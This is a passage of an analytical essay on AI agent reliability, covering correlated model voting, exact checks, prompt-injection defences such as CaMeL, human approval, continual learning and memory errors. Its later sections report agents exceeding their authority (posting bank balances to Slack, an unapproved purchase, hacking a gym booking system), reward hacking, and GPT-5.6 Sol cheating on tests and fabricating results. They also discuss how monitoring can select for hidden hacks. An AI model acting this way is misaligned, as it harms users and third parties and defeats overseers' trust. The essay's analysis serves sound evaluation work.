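Here k is the number of voters, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a ρ of 0.39 among nine models, so together they are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39).

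The nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another set of sentences, the majority answer was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best model. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

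The pattern is similar for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

Asking one model several times has the same problem. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to make repeated attempts at competition mathematics more independent by giving each a different strategy, such as working backwards, and concluded that this does not work.

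Disagreement can also be a signal to stop. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. An expenses agent could leave a row blank when its models disagree.

Sending disagreements to a person helps little with shared errors. In the example with 5% shared failures, the models would disagree on 14% of the charges, which would go to a person. The majority would have been right about most of these. About 6% of the remaining decisions would still be wrong, roughly the same share as with majority voting. In Kohli's experiment, unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

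A firm can also adjust the number of votes it requires. If paying a false claim costs more than delaying a valid one, the firm might require four approvals out of five. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) offers a way to choose this number from past votes while allowing for errors the agents share, but it finds that some error remains however large the committee is.

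### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when a job consists of tiny steps with definite answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

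The researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time. Each request contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and kept asking until the model had given one answer three more times than any other.

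If there are only two candidate answers and the votes are independent, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

where p is the chance that a single answer is right and k is the required lead. With a p of 99.9% and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the whole puzzle succeeds 99.9% of the time. With a p of 99%, the puzzle succeeds only about 34% of the time, but increasing the lead to four raises this to about 99%. A small amount of extra voting can therefore compensate for a much worse model.

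The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The strategy was known, so the model only had to apply it. Each position had one right move and contained everything needed to find it, so the model did not have to read a long history that might include its own mistakes. The harness could count votes by matching answers exactly. The researchers could also calculate the right moves in advance, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample and choose the required vote lead before paying for the full run.

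The errors were also nearly independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. A few moves in the full run were still unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. They were testing whether models could carry out clear instructions reliably, and they left the harder problem of devising the plan mostly to future work. In the expenses job, reading the total from an invoice is a similarly small step with one right answer. But deciding whether to ask a colleague about a shared taxi may have several reasonable answers, and two sensible emails to the colleague will rarely match word for word.

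Voting makes errors more likely when the model is usually wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and a 60% chance of going to a single wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%. A long task can fail because of one such step.

### What exact checks guarantee

A harness can also rely on ordinary code and fixed limits, which do not depend on a model's opinion as a learned verifier does. Each gives a narrow guarantee:

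| Check or limit | What it guarantees | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Whether it works on other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
| Type checker | The program does not use one kind of data where the rules require another, such as text in place of a number | Whether it uses the right number |
| Formal proof | The program meets a mathematical specification on every input that the specification covers | Whether the specification describes what people want |
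| Transaction limit | The agent cannot spend more than a set amount from an account | Whether each payment is justified |
| Undo | A person can restore an earlier version of files or records | Whether anyone notices the mistake in time |
| Isolated workspace | The agent changes only copies | Whether the results are good enough to use |

Tests can miss rare failures. Ron and colleagues admitted only programs that passed 200 random tests, yet 21 of the 48 admitted programs later failed. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A developer would need about 7,100 tests to have a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

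A type checker can rule out a class of mistakes, but an incorrect value often has the expected type and passes the check. One of the students' programs used one point's vertical coordinate instead of another's. Both were numbers, so the compiler accepted the code, which failed on 1,297 of a million inputs. The coding agents' mistake with circles also appeared in Rust, which has strict type checking.

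A formal proof covers every input, and it doesn't matter how unreliable the model that found it was, because a proof checker, which is an ordinary program, will reject any faulty proof. Requiring a proof against a precise version of the anti-missile description would have exposed the circle mistake. But somebody would first have had to settle how programs should compare angles in borderline cases, which the original description left unclear. For most office work, nobody can write such a specification.

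Transaction limits reduce the harm from errors but do not make errors less frequent. If an agent can pay out at most €200 a day and someone reviews the account every seven days, the agent can lose at most €1,400 between reviews. This holds only if every payment goes through the limited account and the agent cannot raise the limit. Twenty agents, each with its own €200 limit, could lose €28,000 in the same week.

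Undo works only for records the firm controls. The harness can sometimes make other actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding outgoing messages for an hour. The delay helps only if somebody checks the messages during that hour. Restoring a backup can erase good work done after the mistake.

Isolated workspaces let an agent try things freely, but they take effort to maintain. Anthropic describes them as safe but notes that each new capability needs configuring. For example, an expenses agent without network access can search only the messages that someone has copied into its workspace. The firm using the agent must also take the finished spreadsheet out of the workspace, and isolation provides no evidence that the rows are correct.

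### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this can work because the model receives the user's request together with the contents of emails or web pages. Having several copies of the model vote offers little protection, because they all read the same planted text.

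Some defences try to make the model less likely to obey such text. The harness may mark which passages come from outsiders or screen them with an input filter. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in tests it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers used only 72 scenarios, ten times each, and had developed them against an older Claude model. An attacker who adapts to the current system might do better.

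Other designs limit what outside text can do even if it misleads a model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. Agents built this way cannot attempt arbitrary tasks.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates planning from reading. In the expenses job, it would work roughly as follows:

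1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox for each charge, extracts the amount and fills in a row.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns the amounts.
3. The harness runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the harness checks whether its rules allow data from that source to be used in that way.

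If an email contains a planted request to forward the mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step for forwarding mail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the planner writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and that the checks on where data came from apply to each tool call.

The email can still supply a false amount. *PlanGuard* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its design. If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", a planner that cannot see the email can confirm that a payment is expected, but not who should receive it or how much it should be. The expenses agent can compare amounts with the card statement, but many tasks have no second source.

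A fixed plan also makes the agent less flexible. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) notes that even harmless errors, such as a missing software component, can break a plan that the agent must follow as written. If an airline's invoice link has expired, an ordinary agent might look for another copy, but an agent with a fixed plan can do so only if the plan covers this case. In effect, the agent becomes a workflow that a model writes anew for each request, so it has trouble with the same unusual charges as other workflows.

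How much this reduces the number of tasks an agent completes depends on the work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss for FIDES, a more flexible design that also tracks the origin of data, on a set of tasks made to test such defences. The loss was much larger for agents that operate desktop programs, because these agents normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a planner wrote out all the possible branches in advance, and the agents kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance on OSWorld, a test of such work. False content on the screen could still lead the agents into the wrong branch.

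Completion rates can also leave out work done by the user, because some designs require the user to authorize any action that depends on untrusted data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how much an agent can do without this authorization.

### How much human approval adds

People are imperfect checkers too. Anthropic's paid testers had an overall catch rate of 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, but this is weaker evidence, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were harmless.

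People and classifiers may also miss the same things. Auto mode's classifier failed to block 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in that study. The testers caught 6 of those 116, but they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Combining the two checks would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might pay more attention, though, if the classifier left them fewer prompts to review.

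The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product does better than people. The company also reports that among real sessions flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm.

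Many users stop reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Users pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, although many may prefer a different approach. A finance department might therefore get more from one review of the finished claim, with the doubtful rows at the top, than from 31 separate requests to approve individual rows.

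## Can agents cope with new situations and learn on the job?

A firm usually tests an agent on past work. Suppose an agent pays supplier invoices, and every supplier so far has printed the amount due as the last figure on the page. The agent may have learned to find the amount due or just to read the last figure. Both rules produce the same payments on every past invoice, so testing it on past invoices can't reveal which rule it learned. If a new supplier prints the price before tax at the bottom of the first page and the tax on a second page, an agent that reads the last figure will underpay that supplier every time.

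An average success rate can hide this weakness, because it depends on the mix of cases:

success rate = (1 − s) × familiar rate + s × unfamiliar rate

An agent's success rate depends on the share of its cases that are unfamiliar. An agent that pays 98% of familiar invoices correctly and 60% of unfamiliar ones has a success rate of 97.2% when 2% of invoices are unfamiliar. If invoices from a new supplier raise that share to 30%, the rate falls to 86.6%, although the agent has not changed.

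The agent could work out the new rules from the first invoice, or it could make a mistake, receive a correction and remember it. In 2026 agents became much better at working out new rules, at least in games. The evidence that they remember and use corrections is weaker.

### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player receives no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, argues that even carefully designed sets of fixed puzzles can lose their value as developers' training data grows to cover them.

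The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human standard scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The score counts only actions that change the game, so reasoning for longer does not lower it. Later levels carry more weight.

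People solved every game. According to The Decoder, the human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, describes the baseline as the median number of actions among people who finished the level, which is easier to match, so early and late scores may not be strictly comparable.

The first results, in March 2026, put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on top with 0.37%, and an April revision put Claude Opus 4.6 on top with 0.50%. Scores then rose quickly:

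| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condense long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own run with similar settings. That run may not cover the same games as the 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows Sol finishing all six levels of a game in which no leading model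 on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping what it had already worked out evidently helped more than reasoning harder at each step. The adapter's best run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. A payment agent whose harness discards its reasoning may have to work out the new supplier's tax rule again on every invoice.

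The models themselves also improved, with the best score in the Standard harness rising from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison of Astra (99.9%) with Sol (7.8%) used a different harness for each, which exaggerated the model's contribution.

A harness can also contain a person's solution to one game. With a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses with built-in knowledge of the test.

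ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to solve the games. But in the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. EconoTimes was still reporting the September scores on 28 October 2026.

It is less clear how far the skill extends beyond games of this kind. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. ARC Prize also notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, whereas a supplier can change its invoices mid-year.

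### What notes, retrieval and long context can store

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning on the job with a single formula:

(new weights, new stored state) = U(old weights, old stored state, experience)

The stored state is whatever the harness keeps for later, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. In most agents that companies use today, the weights stay fixed and only the stored state changes. It can take three forms:

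- Long context keeps the full record of earlier work in the text that the model reads. It preserves every detail, but the text has a maximum length and costs more to process as it grows.
- Retrieval keeps records in a searchable store and shows the model those that resemble the current task. The store can hold years of invoices, but a record helps only if the search finds it.
- Notes are short lessons that the agent writes for itself, such as "this supplier prints the tax on page 2". They are cheap to reread, but the agent has to judge in advance what will matter.

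*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on six kinds of work. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher when it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so the agent has to discard part of what it has learned.

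To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its memory:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves with memory. An agent that scores 40% without memory and 55% with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, cost the most and gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4.

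Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that the full history beats dedicated memory systems is too broad, because with GPT-5.4 a retrieval system called Mem0 gained 20.2% and the full history gained 20.1%. Each task was also a sequence of only tens of problems, far fewer than the invoices a firm receives in a year, and a longer history might not fit in the context. More worryingly, agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

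### Five assignments in the same job

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on professional work in which later assignments build on earlier ones. It has 120 jobs with five assignments each. In one job, a chip team asks the agent to compare its old processor design with the latest version, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, prepare a security review and write warnings for customers. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them to pass and move on to the next.

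The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the jobs, even with feedback and a second try after a failure. Across 17 systems, the median share of jobs still in progress fell from 62.5% after the first assignment to 8.3% after the fifth.

This fall doesn't show that agents fail to learn. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete 24% of the jobs (0.75⁵). Claude Code passed between 66% and 86% of the assignments it reached at each stage, with no clear trend. The researchers acknowledge that to measure learning, they would have to repeat the test with the agent's memory wiped before each job. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) includes such a comparison. Its agents do 100 related tasks both in sequence, keeping the skills they write down, and independently.

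These tests imitate weeks of related work rather than lasting for weeks. Claude Code's entire run through the 120 jobs took 59 hours.

### Why new learning can damage old skills

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training it on a new task can make it worse at an older one. For example, a network with a single weight w might have an error of (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. After training on A, w is 1 and the error on A is 0. Further training on B alone moves w to 3, which removes the error on B but raises the error on A to 4. Training on both tasks together would instead bring w to 2, with an error of 1 on each.

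Training a network on a new task can make it worse at an old one. A network with billions of weights can often do both tasks well, but training on the new task alone does not favour weights that preserve the old one, because the loss measures only performance on the new task. Researchers described this problem, now known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, and Abdi and colleagues observed it in a model trained with evolution strategies. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the training data, penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for older tasks, or freezing the network and training a small set of extra weights.

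Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, compared notes with changes to the weights on the same tasks. An agent worked through 25 kinds of grid puzzle, each of which came up eight times with a new grid. Every wrong answer or request for a worked example cost one point, and failing a puzzle cost 16. The researchers then froze the agent and tested it on new grids for the same 25 puzzles and on 100 unfamiliar puzzles. They measured how much its experience had saved:

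saving = (cost without experience − cost with experience) / cost without experience

| What the small model Qwen3.5-9B kept | Saving on the 25 known puzzles | Saving on unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert instructions for both | 34% | None measurable |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

With expert instructions to write, check and store a program for each puzzle, the stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 74% on known puzzles but nothing measurable on unfamiliar ones. Without those instructions, it wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six notes, chosen before the puzzle was known. The model therefore saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions.

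Training the small model's weights gave it a more general skill, but required a teacher. Lenton and colleagues used DAgger, with GLM-5.3 Flash supplying good moves in the situations the small model reached. Their attempts to train it without a teacher failed. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, the model solved fewer unfamiliar puzzles with the harness than without it. The benchmark doesn't check whether the training harmed skills other than solving puzzles. Lenton works for Unify, which builds agent systems.

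Keeping an agent's weights fixed does not prevent forgetting either. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) points out that improving an agent only for its current tasks can damage its earlier abilities, whether the changes are to weights, skills, workflows or memory.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed, using Gemini 3.6 Flash, that an agent can lose earlier gains when it learns from new tasks. The agent first did tasks in which it had to ask the user for missing information, then similar tasks that supplied all the information and penalised unnecessary questions. GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts, raised success on the first kind of task from 53.8% to 69.3%, but this fell back to 56.3% after the agent did the second kind. A method that retrieved past experiences also lost most of its gain, because the requests looked alike but needed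 opposite behaviour.

A third method, which accepted a change only if it improved results on separate tasks, kept its gain on the first kind of task but did slightly worse than the original agent on the second. Averaged over four sequences of tasks, all three methods improved the agent's results by between 1.4 and 3.7 percentage points.

Agents can forget much more when they rewrite their whole harness. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026), coding agents adapted first to SWE-bench tasks and then to another test, SWT-Bench, after which they could solve almost none of the original tasks. An employer whose agent edits its own instructions should therefore keep some old cases and rerun them after each change.

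### How mistakes become lessons

Learning from use can also make errors permanent. Suppose the payment agent pays the new supplier's first invoice without the tax and nobody notices. The agent notes that the last figure is the amount due, follows the note next time, and treats each unchallenged payment as confirmation. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this "error reproduction", where a stored mistake shapes new work and the agent then learns from that work.

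Checking the work first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, a quarter of the spreadsheets the verifier accepted were wrong, so an agent that learned from all of them would take a quarter of its lessons from wrong ones. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites evidence that grading errors create false memories, and notes that accidental successes can also enter an agent's memory. An attacker can plant false records too.

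*MemDoctor* (2026) tested the effect of bad records by altering information as it entered an agent's memory. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the altered records remained, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted an altered record. The alterations raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images supported the right answer. A payment agent should therefore keep the original invoices as well as its notes about them.

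Deleting a doubtful memory can do as much harm as keeping a false one. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised failures by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models, while removing it raised them by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that depended on it. Deletion may still be safer in practice if the gap leads the agent to look up the original record or ask, since a false memory gives it no reason to check.

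### Running a business for a simulated year

An agent that works for months needs a plan and an accurate picture of the world. *Memory Is a Derivation* found that repeatedly rewriting memories increasingly altered their record of when an event took place and whether it was planned, uncertain or real. If "the supplier will deliver on Friday" becomes "the supplier delivered on Friday", the agent will base its next decisions on stock it does not have.

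Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests this kind of work by having an agent run a simulated vending-machine business. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* recounts that in the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to falling profits by emailing the FBI about an imagined cybercrime. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent manages stock, prices and supplier negotiations for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to exploit it, and deliveries can arrive late.

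Newer models can keep the business going. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, according to Futurism, and Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. In an August test, three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, $11,182, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports. This result can't be compared directly with the February ones because competing models can start a price war or agree to keep prices high.

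An agent's average final balance is weak evidence of reliability. Four runs that end with $10,000 and one that goes bankrupt have the same average as five runs that each end with $8,000. A profitable business can also absorb many mistakes, such as ordering too many crisps, but a single mistake about who is owed money could be serious for a payment agent.

### Will scale supply the missing abilities?

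Some researchers and companies expect larger models and more training environments to be enough. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for this view. In July 2026, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Sol's score of 7.8% was terribly low for games that people find fairly easy, but that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra did so in September, using the adapter. However, the companies have not explained what produced the gains. If much of the improvement came from training on similar puzzles, an employer with unusual procedures may benefit less than the scores suggest.

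David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that data from people will not take AI much further. They expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions, with rewards based on what those actions cause in the world rather than on people judging them in advance. Continual-ARC partly supports this view, because changes to the weights helped with unfamiliar puzzles while notes did not. But the training that worked relied on a stronger model's moves, and the attempts without a teacher failed. Office work also provides few clear rewards, and an underpayment that nobody notices can look like a success.

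Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models lack a world model, meaning an internal way to predict what an action will do. He favours systems that learn world models largely from video and other sensory data. Astra's results contradict the claim that a system built on a language model cannot form a usable model of an unfamiliar environment. Astra recorded the games' rules in a compact notation it devised and used them to plan. In a different harness that let it run code, it wrote programs to simulate moving guards and to compare its predictions with what happened.

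Those games are small and deterministic, though, and LeCun's argument is largely about the physical world. Leading models still make visual mistakes on simple pictures. In Asawa and colleagues' epidemiology task, where the data contained misleading correlations, none of the systems learned much. Those systems ran on models that predate Opus 5 and Astra, so newer ones may do better.

Andrej Karpathy, who led development of Tesla's self-driving software, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that each further "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9% would therefore take as much work as going from 90% to 99%, but remove only a tenth as many failures. He also named the lack of continual learning as one reason useful agents would take about a decade.

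No public series of tests tracks agents on open-ended work as their reliability rises through several nines, so nobody can check his rule directly. GPT-6 Astra, at 62.5% on ShellBench, has not reached the first nine, 90%. Its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in a fixed set of games, so it does not show three nines of reliability. Where steps have exact answers, extra nines can take little added work, as with the additional votes in the million-move puzzle.

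In unfamiliar situations, each further nine of reliability may take more work than Karpathy's rule suggests. If an agent misreads a feature found in one invoice in 100, a firm will see about ten examples in 1,000 invoices. If the remaining errors come from features found in one invoice in 1,000, the firm will need about 10,000 invoices to see ten examples of each. An agent that could learn a supplier's rule from one correction, and remember it without forgetting others, would need far fewer examples.

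## Do agents do what was meant, and stay within their authority?

An agent can finish a task and still do something its user never wanted. A success score can hide three different failures of this kind:

- Misreading an unclear request: the agent settles on the wrong meaning and carries it out competently.
- Reward hacking: the agent earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.
- Exceeding its authority: the agent understands the goal but uses means that nobody allowed.

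Shane Mac, the chief executive of a startup, had one personal agent with read-only access to his bank accounts and another connected to his company's Slack. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, the bank agent posted his account balances to the company Slack because it had confused chat groups with similar names. Mac wrote that the agent had handled an ambiguous instruction badly. Read-only access stops an agent from moving money but not from repeating what it has read.

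As an example of reward hacking, suppose a finance department scores its expenses agent by the number of charges with a receipt attached. If the agent attaches 28 receipts and honestly lists the other three as missing, it scores 28 out of 31. If it instead attaches the Lyon hotel's invoice to those three charges, it scores 31.

Annica Benning's agent exceeded its authority. Mint reports that she had returned a swimsuit and asked for alternatives. The agent sent her a link to approve its choice, then bought a bikini she says she never approved. By her account, the approval step applied to credit cards, but the agent paid with store credit.

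Access therefore differs from authority. The harness determines what an agent can do, while its authority is what people have allowed it to do, and the user is not always the right person to give permission. Anadolu describes an Australian man who reportedly used an agent to get into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation. The man could not have authorised the cancellation because the reservation was not his.

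### Asking too much and asking too little

A clarifying question could have prevented Mac's embarrassment, but an agent that asks about everything is not very useful. If 30 of 100 requests are unclear in a way that matters, an agent that always asks will interrupt its user unnecessarily 70 times, while one that never asks will have to guess 30 times. The agent that always asks would still get full marks on a test made up only of unclear requests.

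The right balance between asking the user and acting on a guess depends on the consequences of each, as with a classifier's threshold for blocking an action. If answering takes the user two minutes and a wrong reading wastes an hour, the agent should ask whenever the chance of misreading is above 1 in 30.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with some information missing. The models had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through its actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption. Newer models may behave differently.

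The study calls missing information "outcome-critical" if the agent fails without it, "divergent" if the agent can produce valid work that the user did not intend, and "benign" if the agent succeeds anyway. Asking about a benign gap interrupts the user needlessly, so GPT-5.2's higher rate is not necessarily better. Divergent gaps are probably the easiest to overlook, because the result looks finished.

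Telling a model to ask when in doubt does not solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained models with two extra rewards. One depends on whether the query really was ambiguous, which discourages both needless and missing questions. The other measures how useful the user's reply was:

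information gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without it)

P is the probability that a separate, frozen model assigns to the right answer. Suppose a user asks for the memos to be sent to Mitchell. If the reply to "Which Mitchell?" raises P from 20% to 80%, the gain is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the reply to "Can you tell me more?" leaves P at 20%, the gain is 0.

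*When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, a test in which one model plays the user and reveals only what the tested model explicitly asks for. The paper also covers users who confidently state something false, which the tested model should question instead of building on.

This kind of training requires knowing the right answer and which requests are unclear. Employers would often disagree about what counts as unclear. One manager might want the agent to ask about every odd restaurant bill, while another would find this maddening. An agent can also lose the habit of asking, as happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment when an agent that had learned to ask moved on to tasks that penalised unnecessary questions.

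### Where the score and the goal part

Asking the user for clarification does not prevent reward hacking, because the agent may already understand the request perfectly. Reward hacking starts in training, where a score is used as a proxy for the goal. The score is accurate on most runs, but an imperfect score rates some bad runs highly. Reinforcement learning makes those runs more likely along with the good ones, because the score is its only information about the goal.

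Let g be the chance that a run earns the reward by doing the task and h the chance that it earns the reward by a hack. Then

share of rewarded runs that are hacks = h / (g + h)

If an agent solves an easy task legitimately in 60% of runs and hacks it in 1%, fewer than 2% of the rewarded runs are hacks. If it solves a hard task legitimately in only 0.5% of runs and still hacks it in 1%, 67% of the rewarded runs are hacks. Training on tasks that the agent can barely do may teach it mostly to hack, especially with GRPO, which gives the most weight to rare successes.

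A stronger search is also more likely to find a hack. If h is 1%, a group of eight runs has about an 8% chance of containing at least one hack, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. A more capable model can raise h itself, because finding a flaw in a grading program takes much the same skill as finding a bug in any other program.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness, and the result depended almost entirely on how it counted those runs:

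| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant to an employer who wants the work done by permitted means, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task legitimately had none been available. Counting cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do, while excluding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

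OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's own account is consistent with METR's. R&D World quotes the GPT-5.6 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), in which OpenAI acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

METR was partly reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it. If a monitor catches nine hacks in ten and training penalises those nine, the tenth is still rewarded, so the remaining hacks will tend to be ones the monitor misses. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

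### Success and harm in office work

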